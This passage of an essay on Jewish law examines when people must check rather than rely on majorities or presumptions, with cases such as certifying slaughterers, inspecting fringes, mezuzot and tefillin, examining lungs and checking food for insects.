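| Rashi, the Ba'al HaMaor and the Ritva | No test needed | No test needed | Permitted |

In practice, testing the slaughterer first makes more sense, because it takes no more effort than testing him later, and if he fails, the owner still has a live animal instead of a carcass nobody may eat. The *Simlah Chadashah*, an eighteenth-century handbook on slaughter, treats Karo's view as the main law because most authorities held it. But the Taz, a seventeenth-century commentary on the code, advises people to test the slaughterer first if they can. The Bach gave the same advice, though he did not think a tenant had to ask a landlord next door. So people who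 read the rented-house passage differently could still agree about slaughterers.

According to Karo, the slaughterer can pass the test without knowing every detail of the law. If he says that he would be unsure about a difficult case and would ask someone, he still counts as knowledgeable. He fails only if he permits something forbidden. The Rema lists the subjects to cover: the laws of slaughter, how to inspect the knife, and how to examine the windpipe and gullet after the cut.

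Even authorities who required a test disagreed about what to ask. A squeamish slaughterer might feel faint and pause during the cut. Karo did not require people to ask about this, because someone who knew the laws would not serve the meat after pausing. Rashba thought fainting was too unusual to worry about. The Rosh wanted people to ask, in case the slaughterer had felt faint and forgotten to mention it.

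If the slaughterer has left, the Rema still requires people to check that he cut through most of the windpipe and gullet, because "whatever can be checked, we check". This rule is very broad, and people do not follow it literally. They could also check the rest of the animal for fatal defects, but they generally check only the lungs.

### Certification

A slaughterer can find out whether he is competent, even though his customers may not know. The Rema therefore rules that even a slaughterer who knows the laws should not rely on the presumption that most slaughterers are competent. He must first slaughter three times in front of an expert, who can see whether he is practised and unlikely to faint.

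This requirement led to a custom of certification, especially among Ashkenazi Jews. Nobody slaughters without the approval of a scholar, who must be satisfied that the candidate knows the laws and has the manual skill. Later authorities specify that the three successful cuts must be consecutive. They usually test candidates on chickens, because a chicken's windpipe and gullet can easily come loose. One of the three should be a rooster, which is harder.

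The Rema writes that where this custom exists, people rely on anyone who comes to slaughter. They do not test him before or afterwards, or examine the windpipe and gullet, because everyone who slaughters already has a scholar's approval, and in some places a written certificate to prove it.

One test by an expert thus replaces a separate test by every customer, and it is probably a better test. A customer who doesn't know the laws of slaughter can't tell whether the answers are right, and questions reveal little about how steady a slaughterer's hand is.

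My Jewish Learning's *Chullin 3* points out that Ravina's views eventually became the norm even though his colleagues rejected them, since slaughterers now go through extensive study and an apprenticeship. A second version of Ravina's teaching is quite close to this practice. It requires a slaughterer to have slaughtered two or three times in front of others without fainting, and certification combines this with a test of knowledge. But the Rema's reasoning is closer to that of Ravina's colleagues, because customers still rely on what is usually true of slaughterers, though certification has made it true more often.

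This works only if the scholars do their job, which customers do not normally check. The *Simlah Chadashah* complains that many scholars hand out certificates without investigating the candidates. It advises people not to eat meat unless they know the slaughterer to be God-fearing or live in a town whose leaders are. Otherwise, they should inspect his knife themselves and ask the neighbours whether he drinks. Other authorities objected to scholars who kept the chickens used in the test and charged for approval, because unsuitable people could then pay to become slaughterers.

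Some questioning of individual slaughterers continued. The Rema told rabbinic courts to investigate slaughterers, and slaughterers to keep reviewing the laws so they would not forget them. The Taz notes that leading rabbis used to retest slaughterers who already had certificates.

### When a slaughterer turns out to be ignorant

Suppose a rabbi tests a slaughterer who has worked for years and finds that he does not know the laws. What about the meat people have already eaten?

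The Rema rules that if the slaughterer was ever certified, the meat he slaughtered earlier remains permitted, on the assumption that he has only now lost his knowledge. If he was never certified, everything he ever slaughtered is forbidden, and people have to purge the pots they cooked it in.

The first half of this ruling relies on last known status. A scholar once established that the slaughterer knew the laws, so he counts as knowing them until someone shows otherwise. He is unlikely to have forgotten everything on the morning of the test, so he may well have slaughtered some of the recent animals badly. But nobody can tell which ones, and the law assumes he forgot at the latest possible date.

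It is less clear why the customers of an uncertified slaughterer cannot rely on the majority. If most slaughterers are experts, why not assume that he used to be one too? The Rema discusses this problem in his earlier commentary, *Darkhei Moshe, Yoreh De'ah 81:2* (on Sefaria). Rashba had ruled that when an animal turns out to have a fatal defect, people can assume the defect is recent, because most animals are sound. Yet in a responsum about a slaughterer, Rashba refused to reason from the majority in this way.

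The Rema suggests that the two majorities differ because the majority of sound animals covers every animal in the world, while the majority of experts exists only among slaughterers. Most people are not experts, so the majority does not give any particular person a presumption of expertise. Koppel raised the same problem about uncountable majorities, where the answer depends on which class one uses. Before the test, the man counts as a slaughterer and is probably competent, but after he fails, he counts as an ordinary person who probably never learned.

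This makes some sense, because animals are usually healthy before they become ill, but nobody is born knowing the laws of slaughter. If someone fails a test today and there is no evidence that he ever knew the answers, he most likely never did.

The choice of class also matters for Jews who habitually break religious law. Maimonides and Karo let such a person slaughter only if people know he is an expert, so they do not apply the usual majority to him. In an excerpt on Dafyomi.co.il, Rabbi Akiva Eiger asks what source they had for thinking most transgressors are not experts.

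The ruling on uncertified slaughterers weakens the Rosh's reassurance. As far as anyone knows, a family that forgets to test the slaughterer has not eaten forbidden food. But if he has no certificate and fails someone else's test a year later, all the meat the family bought from him becomes forbidden retroactively, and it has to purge its pots.

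## Why checking is required: two explanations

Karo rules that a customer may not eat an unknown slaughterer's meat while the slaughterer is present and untested, but may eat it once the slaughterer has left. The slaughterer is just as likely to be competent in both cases, so why does it matter whether someone can ask him?

Taragin suggests two possible reasons. One is that the customer really is in doubt, and Jewish law expects people in doubt to take some care before relying on what is usually true. A majority is good evidence, but it can be wrong, so people should rely on it only when they have nothing better.

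The other explanation is that the customer is not legally in doubt, because the slaughterer knows how he was trained. If a fact is doubtful only when nobody knows it, the customer is merely uninformed, and the rules for settling doubts, including majority and presumption, don't apply. The customer therefore has nothing to rely on and has to ask. Aiken's narrow definition of doubt supports much the same conclusion.

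Both explanations are a modern reading. Taragin introduces one with "presumably" and the other with "perhaps", and then looks for signs of them in medieval rulings. They give different answers in three cases:

| Case | If the law demands more care | If there is no legal doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A child says that the landlord searched the house | Probably enough, since the tenant has made some effort | Not enough, since a child is not a valid witness |
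| Nobody has opened the egg yet | Open it and look for blood | No need to look, since nobody knows what is inside |
| The seller has almost certainly tithed his produce | No need to ask him | Ask him, since he knows |

The no-doubt explanation must be more precise before anyone can test it. A slaughterer who has left town still knows how he was trained, yet Karo lets people eat his meat. So it isn't enough for someone to have the answer; that person must also be within reach. Taragin makes a similar adjustment for checks that take a lot of effort, suggesting that a doubt might disappear only if the information is easy to get.

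### A child's word

According to one of the Ri's answers about the rented house, a tenant who hears from a child that the search took place does not have to ask the landlord. Taragin takes this as a sign that the duty is about care. If the landlord's knowledge ruled out any use of the presumption, the tenant would need real evidence instead, and a child's word does not normally count as evidence. But if the tenant only has to make some effort to find out, listening to the child could be enough.

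This inference is sensible, but Taragin himself doubts how much it can support, because the Ri was explaining a preliminary stage of the Talmud's argument and Tosafot may not have held the same view by the end of that argument.

Another problem is that the two explanations would give the same answer at the later stage. Yeshivat Har Etzion's study guide notes that the rabbis accept a child's word there on rabbinic matters such as the search, which makes it valid evidence about leaven, though not elsewhere. A tenant who needed real evidence would therefore have it. A child's word about a biblical matter, such as whether a slaughterer knew the laws, would better distinguish the two explanations.

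### Eggs

Some eggs contain a spot of blood, which Jews may not eat. Rabbi Yitzchak Dvir gives two reasons for this in his Hebrew article *Checking Eggs for Blood* (2022). In a fertilised egg, the blood may be the beginning of a chick, which biblical law forbids, so people have to throw the whole egg away. In an unfertilised egg, biblical law permits the blood, but the rabbis banned it because eating it looks like eating ordinary blood. People can remove the spot and eat the rest. Nearly all eggs sold in Israel today are unfertilised, but most were fertilised when medieval authorities first mentioned the custom of checking them.

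In a comment on Beitza 16b, in the volume on festivals (Hebrew text at AlHaTorah), Tosafot discuss whether Jews may buy bread that non-Jewish bakers have kneaded with eggs. One worry is that the eggs had blood in them, and Tosafot reply that most eggs don't. They add that people do check for blood when they put eggs into a sauce, but that this is "merely a stringency", since unchecked eggs are permitted.

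Taragin thinks this could support the no-doubt explanation. A landlord knows whether he searched his house, but nobody knows what is inside an unopened egg, so the doubt about the egg is real and people may settle it by the majority. If the law demanded more care, they should have to open the egg and look, which takes a few seconds. Taragin also raises a simpler possibility, that the scholars who wrote this comment did not accept the duty to check.

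The bread doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because nobody can inspect an egg already baked into a loaf. The test therefore depends entirely on the remark about the sauce, and the reason Tosafot give for that remark is not very convincing. Unchecked eggs could be permitted after the fact even if people had a duty to check them at the outset, as with Karo's untested slaughterer. Still, Tosafot call the check a stringency, which is hard to reconcile with a duty.

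The rarity of blood could also explain the eggs, without the no-doubt explanation. Dvir gives rates of about 1% for white eggs and 5% for brown ones. Someone who had to take reasonable care could decide that a 1% chance of blood was not worth worrying about, especially if the blood would usually be visible. But the Bach thought blood was common enough to make checking a legal duty. If he and Tosafot were disagreeing about how often a problem must occur before people have to look for it, we can learn little from the eggs about what a doubt is.

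Practice falls somewhere in between. The Rema recorded a custom of checking eggs before use, and Sephardic authorities adopted it too, but Dvir says that it applies only where people can check. If someone has already mixed unchecked eggs into a dish, the dish is permitted. People may also boil an egg in its shell, although they can't look inside it first. This suggests that checking isn't a strict duty, since boiling would be an easy way to avoid it.

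The no-doubt explanation also has a weakness in the case of the eggs. If a doubt disappears whenever the answer is easy to get, there should be no doubt about an egg, since cracking it open is easier than walking down the street to a landlord. To permit the egg but still require the tenant to ask the landlord, the explanation must apply only when another person already knows the answer and is available to give it. That rule is possible, but Tosafot's comment on eggs doesn't mention whether anyone knows the answer.

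### The scrupulous seller

Produce is forbidden until someone has set aside the priests' share and the tithes, but customers do not have to ask a scrupulous seller (*chaver*) whether he has done so.

In Tosafot's answer, as Taragin reports it, the seller's case differs from the landlord's because such a seller is more careful and therefore more reliable. His reliability would make no difference if someone knowing the answer were enough to remove the doubt. The seller knows whether he tithed, just as the landlord knows whether he searched, so customers would have to ask him however reliable he was.

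Taragin finds the same idea in the Ramban's argument about incompetent slaughterers. That argument implies that customers would not have to question anyone if the overwhelming majority of slaughterers were competent. Both views fit a duty to take care. When a person can ask, relying on an ordinary majority is too risky, but relying on a very strong one may not be.

The wider law of tithes also separates strong presumptions from weaker ones. A later Hebrew discussion on Sefaria notes that most ordinary people tithed too, yet the rabbis still required buyers to tithe the produce themselves. The heirs of a scrupulous man, however, could rely on the presumption that he had tithed, so a presumption about one man could count for more than the practice of most people. But the rule about ordinary people's produce was a special decree that applied whether or not the seller was available to ask, so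 it is only indirect evidence about the duty to check.

A defender of the no-doubt explanation could reply that nobody seriously wonders whether a scrupulous seller has tithed, so there is nothing to ask him. This reply works, but it makes the customer's doubt depend on how trustworthy the seller is, as well as on whether he knows the answer and can be reached. The explanation is then hard to distinguish from a rule that people should take more care when the evidence is weaker.

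The three cases weakly favour the view that the duty is a demand for care. The case of the sellers is the best evidence for it. The case of the child's word supports it only if the Ri's answer still holds after the rest of the Talmud's argument, and the case of the eggs counts against it only if blood in eggs is common enough to worry about. The evidence also comes from only a few scholars. The cases of the child and the sellers both depend on the Ri's reading of the rented house, and the comment on eggs may reflect someone else's theory, since many scholars contributed to Tosafot.

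### Doubts that come from ignorance

The established maxim that a doubt arising from ignorance is not a doubt (*safek chesron yedi'ah*) sounds a lot like the no-doubt explanation. In *Between Doubt and Lack of Knowledge*, an exchange on Abraham's website, a reader traces the maxim to section 98 of *Yoreh De'ah* and gives the example of a piece of meat that falls into a pot of milk. The milk has to be sixty times the meat, and the cook doesn't know how to work out whether it is.

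The idea is older than the code. *Tal Chaim* (2021), a Hebrew study of the rules for deciding Jewish law, begins with *Sefer HaTerumah*, a French work from around 1200. Suppose something forbidden falls into a pot, and the question is one of rabbinic law. If the liquid spills and nobody can tell how much there was, the doubt is real and people may be lenient. But if the pot is still full and the cook can't estimate the amounts, there is no real doubt and so no room for leniency, because "the opinion of fools is nothing" and a wise person could work it out.

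Rashba wrote something similar about stains. A woman finds a bloodstain on a garment that she washed after her period, and she needs to know whether it was there before the wash. According to one Talmudic opinion, a stain that has been through the wash looks different from a fresh one. If she has lost the garment, she may be lenient. If she still has it but can't tell which kind the stain is, Rashba was inclined to be strict, because "if this one is not expert, another will recognise it".

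The Shach (Rabbi Shabbetai ha-Kohen), a seventeenth-century commentator on the code, gave this line as his reason for being strict about such stains. An earlier commentary, the *Prisha* (Sefaria, *Prisha, Yoreh De'ah 190:71*), gives the same reason and adds that it appears in several other places.

*Tal Chaim* asks, much as Taragin does, whether the maxim means that no doubt exists or that the doubt exists but without the usual leniency. The two readings may differ when the wise person lives far away. If his knowledge cancels the doubt, the distance is irrelevant, but if the rabbis only withheld leniency from people who could ask, they might have excused someone from a long journey. *Tal Chaim* prefers the first reading because *Sefer HaTerumah* and Rashba say outright that such a thing is not called a doubt, and because the remark about fools is a judgement on the person's understanding,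 not an instruction to go and ask.

### Whose ignorance counts

If any gap in a person's knowledge were enough to rule out a doubt, almost nothing would be in doubt, since some great scholar might always know the answer. *Tal Chaim* therefore argues that the "wise person" in these texts is a sensible person. Estimating what is in a pot takes no religious learning. The maxim applies to a person who fails at something competent people can generally do. If the rabbis of a town can't resolve a question, their doubt is real, even if a greater authority elsewhere could settle it.

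Later authorities disagreed about when a doubt is mere ignorance. Their test case was cheese from an animal that was found after slaughter to have an adhesion on its lung. The Rosh had permitted the cheese because of a double doubt, meaning two independent doubts that would both have to turn out badly for the cheese to be forbidden. The adhesion might not have been a fatal defect, and even if it was, it might have formed after the milking. But the first doubt existed only because people no longer trusted themselves to examine adhesions, so the authorities had to explain why it was not mere ignorance.

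The Taz answered that the whole generation lacked the skill, and that a person's ignorance creates a doubt only when no one else could resolve it. The Shach rejected this. He held that the doubt was real because people could have examined the lung, by inflating it or using lukewarm water, and had only chosen to be strict. *Tal Chaim* finds this hard to follow, since being able to check should make a doubt weaker.

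The *Beit Shmuel*, a commentary on the marriage laws, takes the strictest position, that even ignorance shared by the whole world does not count as a doubt. It cites a strict ruling about whether a girl had legally come of age, where later authorities trusted nobody to carry out the examination. *Tal Chaim* replies that the rabbis had required the examination itself in that case, so being unable to do it was no excuse.

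The Meiri, a medieval authority from Provence, did not accept the maxim for stains. If a woman can't tell an old stain from a new one, he wrote, she still has a rabbinic doubt and may be lenient. He knew of others who would send her to an expert, but he did not require it. There is a good argument for his view. A woman who has lost the garment doesn't know what the stain looked like, and everyone agrees that she is in doubt. It isn't obvious why her ignorance should count while ignorance caused by an untrained eye should not. Rashba answers that another person could still identify the stain if the garment is there, but this makes the woman's doubt depend on what other people can see.

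Even if the Meiri is wrong, the maxim supports the no-doubt explanation less than its wording suggests. It bars people from using the lenient rule for rabbinic doubts, but it doesn't follow that they can't rely on a majority. If the maxim ruled that out too, nobody could eat an unopened egg, since anyone can recognise blood. The tenant also isn't much like the cook who can't estimate, because a cleverer cook could look into the pot and see the answer, while a cleverer tenant still wouldn't know what the landlord did last night.

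Some authorities did treat ignorance as a real doubt. Rabbeinu Peretz, a thirteenth-century French scholar, repeated the ruling of *Sefer HaTerumah* but wrote only that the lenient rule does not apply, without denying that there is a doubt. The Rema, discussing a bird with a dislocated wing, suggested that a doubt caused by ignorance can count as one half of a double doubt, which implies that it is a real doubt.

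## Which presumptions may stand without a check

People use a ritual bath without first measuring the water, although they could, but a tenant whose landlord is in town has to ask whether the house was searched for leaven. Both cases involve a presumption, so anyone who accepts a duty to check needs a way to tell which presumptions people may rely on without checking.

Much of the argument is about fringes (*tzitzit*). The Bible commands people to put them on the corners of a four-cornered garment. Observant men wear such a garment every day and say a blessing when they put it on. A torn string can make the fringes invalid. A man who inspected his fringes yesterday has good reason to think they are still intact, but Karo tells him to check them again before the blessing. The ruling is in section 8 of *Orach Chaim*, the part of the *Shulchan Aruch* on daily life and festivals.

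### The dispute about fringes

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Simanim 8:1-8:13 The Wearing of Tzitzit* reports that the ruling puzzled medieval and later authorities, because fringes that someone has checked should count as valid until there is evidence that they aren't. The Rosh concluded that nobody has to check them. Most authorities disagreed with him, though their reasons differed.

The Taz requires the check because a man who says the blessing over torn fringes has used God's name in vain, which is serious enough that he shouldn't rely on a presumption. Yesterday's inspection is enough for wearing the garment.

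The Magen Avraham (Rabbi Abraham Gombiner, in seventeenth-century Poland) gave two other reasons. One is the duty to check, since people may rely on a presumption only when they can't find out the facts. The other is that this presumption is weak, because strings fray and break in normal use.

These reasons lead to different rulings for a man who puts on two fringed garments and says one blessing for both. The Taz requires him to inspect only the first, though *Checking Tzitzis prior to wearing* reports that the Taz still thought it proper to inspect both. The Magen Avraham requires him to inspect both, and the *Mishnah Berurah* agrees.

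The two also disagreed about whether to check the strings above the knots, where they pass through the hole in the garment. The Taz wanted people to check there, and the Magen Avraham did not. According to OU Kosher's *Checking Tallis Strings*, Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century, traced this dispute to their reasons for checking. He found it strange that two scholars would argue about how often strings break there, which is easy to observe. For the Magen Avraham, a presumption weakens when a thing naturally wears out. The strings below the knots wear out because people handle them, but only an accident, such as a slip with a knife, would cut the ones above, and the chance of an accident is not enough to undermine a presumption. The Taz was worried about the blessing, which would be wasted however the string had broken.

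Feinstein's explanation is neat, but the Taz said that strings often tear at the hole, so the two may have disagreed about the facts after all. The explanation also relies entirely on the Magen Avraham's point about wear. If people had to check whatever they could, they would also have to check the strings above the knots, which are just as easy to see.

Authorities disagree about whether the inspection is a duty. OU Kosher's *Checking Tzitzis Strings* reports that the *Mishnah Berurah* and many others require it, but that the *Aruch HaShulchan*, a late nineteenth-century code, and Rabbi Ovadia Yosef, a leading modern Sephardic authority, considered it pious conduct. Some recent authorities excuse people from it because modern strings rarely tear. Rabbi Moshe Sternbuch saw an argument for leniency with especially thick strings but decided against it because no earlier authority had distinguished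 between thick and thin ones.

### Last known status against normal conduct

A man may wear a second garment without inspecting its fringes, but a tenant may not move into a house without asking about leaven. The Ritva explains the difference by treating leaven as a special case. Yakovson also suggests an explanation that would apply more widely. The man knows that his fringes were valid yesterday and is unsure only whether something has happened to them since. The tenant has never known the house to be free of leaven, so he is relying on how landlords generally behave, which Yakovson considers a weaker kind of presumption than last known status.

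This is plausible for landlords, but some presumptions about conduct are much stronger. The Hebrew discussion of tithes on Sefaria ranks them above a majority, which in turn ranks above last known status. Part of its evidence comes from lawsuits. A court will not take money from a defendant merely because most people in his position would owe it, since he may be in the minority. But if a borrower claims to have repaid a loan before it was due, the court makes him pay, because it presumes that nobody repays early. On this account, a majority always has exceptions, but this kind of presumption has none, so the court treats the borrower as if the judges had seen for themselves that he didn't pay.

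The same discussion quotes Rabbi Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century Italian authority, on why last known status has so little force against such a presumption. The rule about status only stops people from assuming a change they have no reason to believe in, so it doesn't help when they do have a reason.

By this standard, relying on a landlord would be safer than relying on the fringes' condition yesterday if landlords always searched, but some presumably don't. The Ri's comparison of landlords with scrupulous sellers of produce also implies that landlords are less reliable than the sellers. So it matters how consistently people follow the practice in question, and a rule that always prefers last known status doesn't account for this.

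### Majority against presumption

The Magen Avraham did not require people to search every slaughtered animal for all eighteen fatal defects, though his rule that people must check whatever they can would seem to demand it. Yakovson explains that, for the Magen Avraham, a majority is stronger than a presumption. Most animals are sound, and that is enough to permit the meat without a search, even though the animal was forbidden while it was alive. The fringes have only a presumption in their favour, so their owner must check them.

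Karo requires people to test a slaughterer who is present, even though most slaughterers are competent. A majority is therefore not enough by itself to excuse people from checking.

Rabbi Joseph Teomim, an eighteenth-century authority, takes the landlord and the slaughterer together as evidence that people must check where they can, and then asks why nobody searches for the eighteen defects (*Peri Megadim on Yoreh De'ah, Introduction to Siman 39*, Sefaria). He adopts an answer from an earlier work, the *Minchat Yaakov*, that people may rely on a presumption when checking takes real trouble. Otherwise they must check, even if they have a majority or a double doubt in their favor. Teomim remarks that no trouble is greater than searching an animal for tiny holes.

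Teomim finds support for this in the rabbis' question about whether to trouble the tenant to search. He argues that if a presumption can spare the tenant that trouble, a majority certainly can, because it is stronger. So he agrees with the Magen Avraham that a majority is stronger than a presumption, but he doesn't think this decides when people have to check.

The effort a check takes explains the cases of the landlord, the slaughterer and the fringes, which are all easy to check. It fits less well with a Talmudic case that Rashba cited, about a ewe that dragged its hind legs. One rabbi put this down to sciatica, and another worried that the spinal cord was severed, which would make the ewe a tereifa. Rashba inferred that people did not have to check, because sciatica is common. Teomim doubted several of Rashba's other proofs but found this one convincing. Yet a person checking this ewe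 would have had to look in only one place, and the dragging legs were a good reason to look there.

### Keeping a status against changing it

Rabbi Shneur Zalman of Liadi (1745–1812), the founder of the Chabad Hasidic movement, wrote his own version of the *Shulchan Aruch*, the *Shulchan Aruch HaRav*. In section 437, translated by Chabad.org as *When a Person Rents a House to a Tenant*, he rules that the tenant must ask whether the house was searched for leaven if the landlord, the landlord's wife or another member of the household is in town. He accepts the presumption that Jews are decent people who search on time. But the house was known to contain leaven all year, and the tenant would be relying on that presumption to conclude that the leaven is gone. At the outset, people may not rely on a presumption in this way if they can find out the truth. If nobody from the household is in town,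 the tenant may rely on it and only has to renounce any leaven that might be left.

If the tenant forgot to renounce the leaven before the deadline on the morning of the fourteenth, biblical law requires a search, and he can no longer accept the word of a woman, a slave or a child.

Shneur Zalman's reason for asking the landlord has an advantage over Yakovson's because it depends only on whether the presumption has something to overcome, not on a general ranking of presumptions. It would also explain why people have to question a slaughterer, since they rely on his competence to change the status of an animal that was forbidden while alive. But people also rely on the fact that most animals are sound to overcome the same forbidden status, and nobody has to search for most defects. The rule would therefore have to treat majorities differently from presumptions, or make an exception for checks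 that take a lot of work.

In the seemingly opposite case of fringes, a man who presumes that they are still valid isn't changing anything, but Shneur Zalman requires him to inspect them every day, on every garment he wears. People tread on their fringes and break them in other ways, so nobody can presume forever that they are intact. In *Laws Relating to Tzitzis and Enwrapping Oneself*, Shneur Zalman explains that someone who doesn't look when he says the blessing will never look. The rabbis therefore set a daily inspection.

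Apart from that inspection, he lets people rely on the presumption quite freely. A man who has checked his fringes in the morning may take the garment off and put it on again without looking. He doesn't have to check the next day either, if he put the garment in a particular place after inspecting it and finds it there undisturbed. If checking would make him miss prayers with the congregation, he may rely on what he saw the day before.

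The daily inspection deals with a risk that builds up over time. Suppose a string has a one in a thousand chance of breaking each day. The presumption that it has survived since yesterday would almost always be right, but a man who relied on it every morning for a year would have about a 31% chance of ending up with a broken string.

### A garment and a rented house

Suppose a man rents a house on the morning of the fourteenth of Nisan while the landlord is still in town. He is wearing a fringed garment that he inspected the day before, and over it a prayer shawl whose blessing covers both. The table adds two cases because the three distinctions give the same result for the house if owners' usual practice counts only as a presumption.

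| Case | Status is stronger than conduct | Majority is stronger than presumption | Changing a status requires a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The garment he inspected yesterday | No need to look | Look | No need to look |
| The rented house | Ask | Ask, unless "most owners search" counts as a majority | Ask |
| A new house that nobody has lived in, where the builders may have eaten bread | Ask | Ask, with the same exception | No need to ask |
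| An animal that may have a hidden defect | No answer, since this is a majority | No need to search | Search, unless majorities are exempt |

The table applies each distinction by itself, so its results do not always match the rulings of the person who proposed the distinction. For example, Shneur Zalman would require the man to look at the garment because of the daily inspection.

The distinction between majority and presumption is the hardest to apply to the house, since what owners normally do could count as either. The case of the new house shows how the other two distinctions differ. The tenant still relies on the landlord's conduct, but there is no longer a year of known leaven to count against it. Someone who thinks that conduct is weak evidence in itself would still want him to ask.

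### Mezuzot and tefillin

Rabbis also set schedules for checking things that nobody has particular reason to suspect. A *mezuzah* is a parchment of biblical verses that Jews fix to a doorpost. Raskin's *Checking My Own Mezuzos* cites the Talmud's rule that people must check a private mezuzah twice in seven years and a public one twice in fifty. Rashi's reason for the difference is that if the public had too much to do, each person would leave it to someone else.

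The schedule reflects what people will actually do as well as how fast ink decays, since parchment presumably doesn't last seven times longer on a public doorpost. That also explains why some authorities want synagogues with a caretaker to follow the private schedule, because checking is the caretaker's job.

Later checks can be simpler than the first. The Chatam Sofer, a leading authority in early nineteenth-century Hungary, held that once someone has checked a mezuzah thoroughly, nobody has to look for missing letters again. They only have to see whether the ink has cracked or smudged, which owners can do without a scribe. Ink can deteriorate over time, but the scribe's omissions don't change, so it makes sense to repeat only the ink check.

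*Tefillin* are leather boxes containing parchments, which men wear for weekday morning prayers. All Daf's *Checking One's Tzitzit* gives the usual ruling that people never have to check them unless something, such as a fall into water, could have damaged them. It cites section 39 of *Orach Chaim* for the presumption that they remain valid. The parchment stays closed inside its box, so it gets much less wear than fringes do.

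The *Mechilta*, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, is stricter. According to Rabbi Fuchs in the Jewish Press, it takes the biblical words "from days to days" to mean that people should check their tefillin every year. The *Mishkenot Yaakov*, a nineteenth-century collection of responsa, uses this to argue for a general duty to check. It reasons that most tefillin are still valid a year after an inspection, so if the Bible still requires another inspection, people must check even when they could rely on a majority or a presumption.

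This argument implies that the duty is biblical, which the discussion in Chullin did not establish. But if biblical law required people to check whatever they could, it would require them to inspect an animal's lungs, and that inspection is only a rabbinic requirement.

Rabbi Meir Simcha of Dvinsk, in his Torah commentary *Meshech Chochmah*, explains when a presumption needs a check by distinguishing commandments from prohibitions. A man who wears invalid tefillin has not fulfilled the commandment, however reasonable it was to think that they were valid. Someone who eats a tereifa (an animal with a fatal defect) because most animals are sound has broken a prohibition, but through no fault of his own. Biblical law therefore requires a check in the first case but not in the second.

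Fuchs connects this with a problem raised by Maimonides' view that biblical law permits what is only possibly forbidden. On that view, people could eat the Passover lamb even if it might be a tereifa, so eating it would not prove that one may rely on a majority. Later authorities, including Rabbi Akiva Eiger, replied that eating the lamb is a commandment, and that leniency about doubts does not let someone count a commandment as fulfilled when he may not have done so. The rabbis therefore still needed to rely on the majority to establish that he had fulfilled it.

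The distinction would also explain why people inspect their fringes but don't search an animal for every defect. But it does not explain the usual ruling on tefillin. Wearing them is a commandment too, yet people wear them for years without opening the boxes.

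## How common an error must be before checking is required

People don't examine most of a slaughtered animal, much as they don't open tefillin, because nothing suggests a problem. The lungs are the exception. Karo requires people to check them for adhesions (*Yoreh De'ah* 39, translated in Stein Hain, 2025, *Does a Statistical Minority (Mi'ut) Matter?*). An adhesion (*sircha*) is a strand of tissue that grows out of the lung and often attaches it to something else. Karo adds that a snake will bite anyone who eats the meat without this inspection.

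If lungs are special because they have defects more often than other organs, checking should become a duty at some rate of error. Authorities have proposed rates from about 2.5% to nearly 50%, and it often isn't clear what the percentage is a percentage of.

### Why the lungs

Rashi's reason for checking the lung was that its defects are common. *Machzor Vitry, Laws of Unslaughterable Animals* (on Sefaria), a text from Rashi's school, explains that the lung is prone to defects because it absorbs all kinds of liquid.

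Rashba reported an objection to this, apparently from his teacher Rabbeinu Yonah. If adhesions grow over holes, as Rashi thought, then many lungs have holes, and people ought to check for holes too, by inflating every lung to see whether it leaks. In Sefaria's text of his introduction, Teomim mentions the reply that a hole quickly grows a crust, so a hole without an adhesion is rare. The Rema records that Ashkenazi communities did inflate every lung, but he accepted the practice of places that inflated a lung only when an adhesion had come away when rubbed.

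Rabbeinu Yonah had two explanations of his own. Adhesions are easy to see, so a customer might notice one after the butcher had sold the rest of the animal. All the other customers would then have to throw away their food and break their pots, and some of them might not. Also, someone who has the lung in front of him and doesn't look at it seems to be shutting his eyes to a prohibition. Teomim's point that the lungs take little effort to check is close to this one, as Klass (2026) remarks in *Aiding or Abetting?*

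These reasons don't require the same checks. If the reason is frequency, people must look for a common defect even when it is hard to find. If the reason is that people may not shut their eyes to a defect, they don't have to look for a hidden one, even if it is common. Some later authorities concluded that this second reason also requires people to look for an obvious defect, even if it is rare. Rashba himself noticed that it would let people eat some of the meat before the animal is opened, since nobody can see the lung yet and so nobody is shutting their eyes to anything. He refused to allow this because Jews had always treated it as forbidden.

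Fattened geese often had holes in the gullet that were hard to spot, and even finding a hole didn't make it certain that the goose was a tereifa. A person who skipped this check could hardly be accused of ignoring the obvious, yet the Rema wrote that his town checked the gullets because the problem was common. Dvir, in a Hebrew article on the duty to look for insects (2024), uses this case to argue that most authorities cared about frequency. His evidence is fairly strong, though he was arguing against a writer who wanted to excuse people from looking for insects that are hard to see. Rashba also gave frequency as the only reason in the short version of his own code, and Teomim took this to be the reason Rashba found most convincing.

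### The Ramban's general rule

The Ramban applied the reasoning about lungs to all of Jewish law. According to Din Online, a website on Jewish law, he held that people must check for any failure that occurs in a common minority of cases (*mi'ut hamatzui*), even though most cases are fine. Dvir lists later rulings that apply the idea to miscarriages, cheese made by non-Jews, and the risks a person must take to rescue someone who is ill.

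A common minority can rule out relying on a presumption even when checking is impossible. Rabbi Yair Hoffman cites a comment of Tosafot about a man who falls from a ship into the open sea. Most such men drown, but enough survive that his wife may not remarry on the assumption that he is dead, even though nobody can check.

The law is more lenient about lungs. If a dog runs off with the lung before anyone has inspected it, Karo permits the meat. The Rema cites stricter authorities and permits it only if the owner would otherwise suffer a large loss, or if the animal was a kid, a lamb or a wild animal, in which adhesions are uncommon.

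If the owner throws the lung away on purpose, the Ramban forbids the meat. Teomim compares this to deliberately diluting a forbidden food until the law disregards it, which people may not do even when the prohibition is only rabbinic. The meat is no more likely to be bad than if a dog had taken the lung, but, as with waiting for an untested slaughterer to leave, people may not arrange to be unable to check. (Authorities also disagree about a slaughterer who declines to inspect because the owner would eat the meat regardless.)

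### Insects in food

The rule about lungs is mostly a matter for butchers. In an ordinary kitchen, the common minority matters because of insects.

Eating a tiny insect can break up to six biblical prohibitions, compared with one for eating pork, according to Rabbi Shlomo Gissinger in *Guide to Bedikas Tola'im*, a booklet from an American kosher certifier. The sixty-to-one rule for diluting forbidden food in a mixture doesn't apply to a whole insect, which remains forbidden even in a thousand times as much food.

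The duty to check fruit for worms comes from a Talmudic remark that people may eat dates from a jar once the dates are twelve months old, because no boneless creature lives longer than that. This implies that younger dates are a problem. Neria Cohen, an Israeli army rabbi, explains in the Hebrew article *Checking Leaves for Worms* (2023) that Rashi took the passage to be about dates known to have worms. Most medieval authorities thought it meant any dates, since dates are prone to worms. Karo followed the majority, and in section 84 of *Yoreh De'ah* he forbids eating any fruit that tends to get worms on the tree without first looking inside it.

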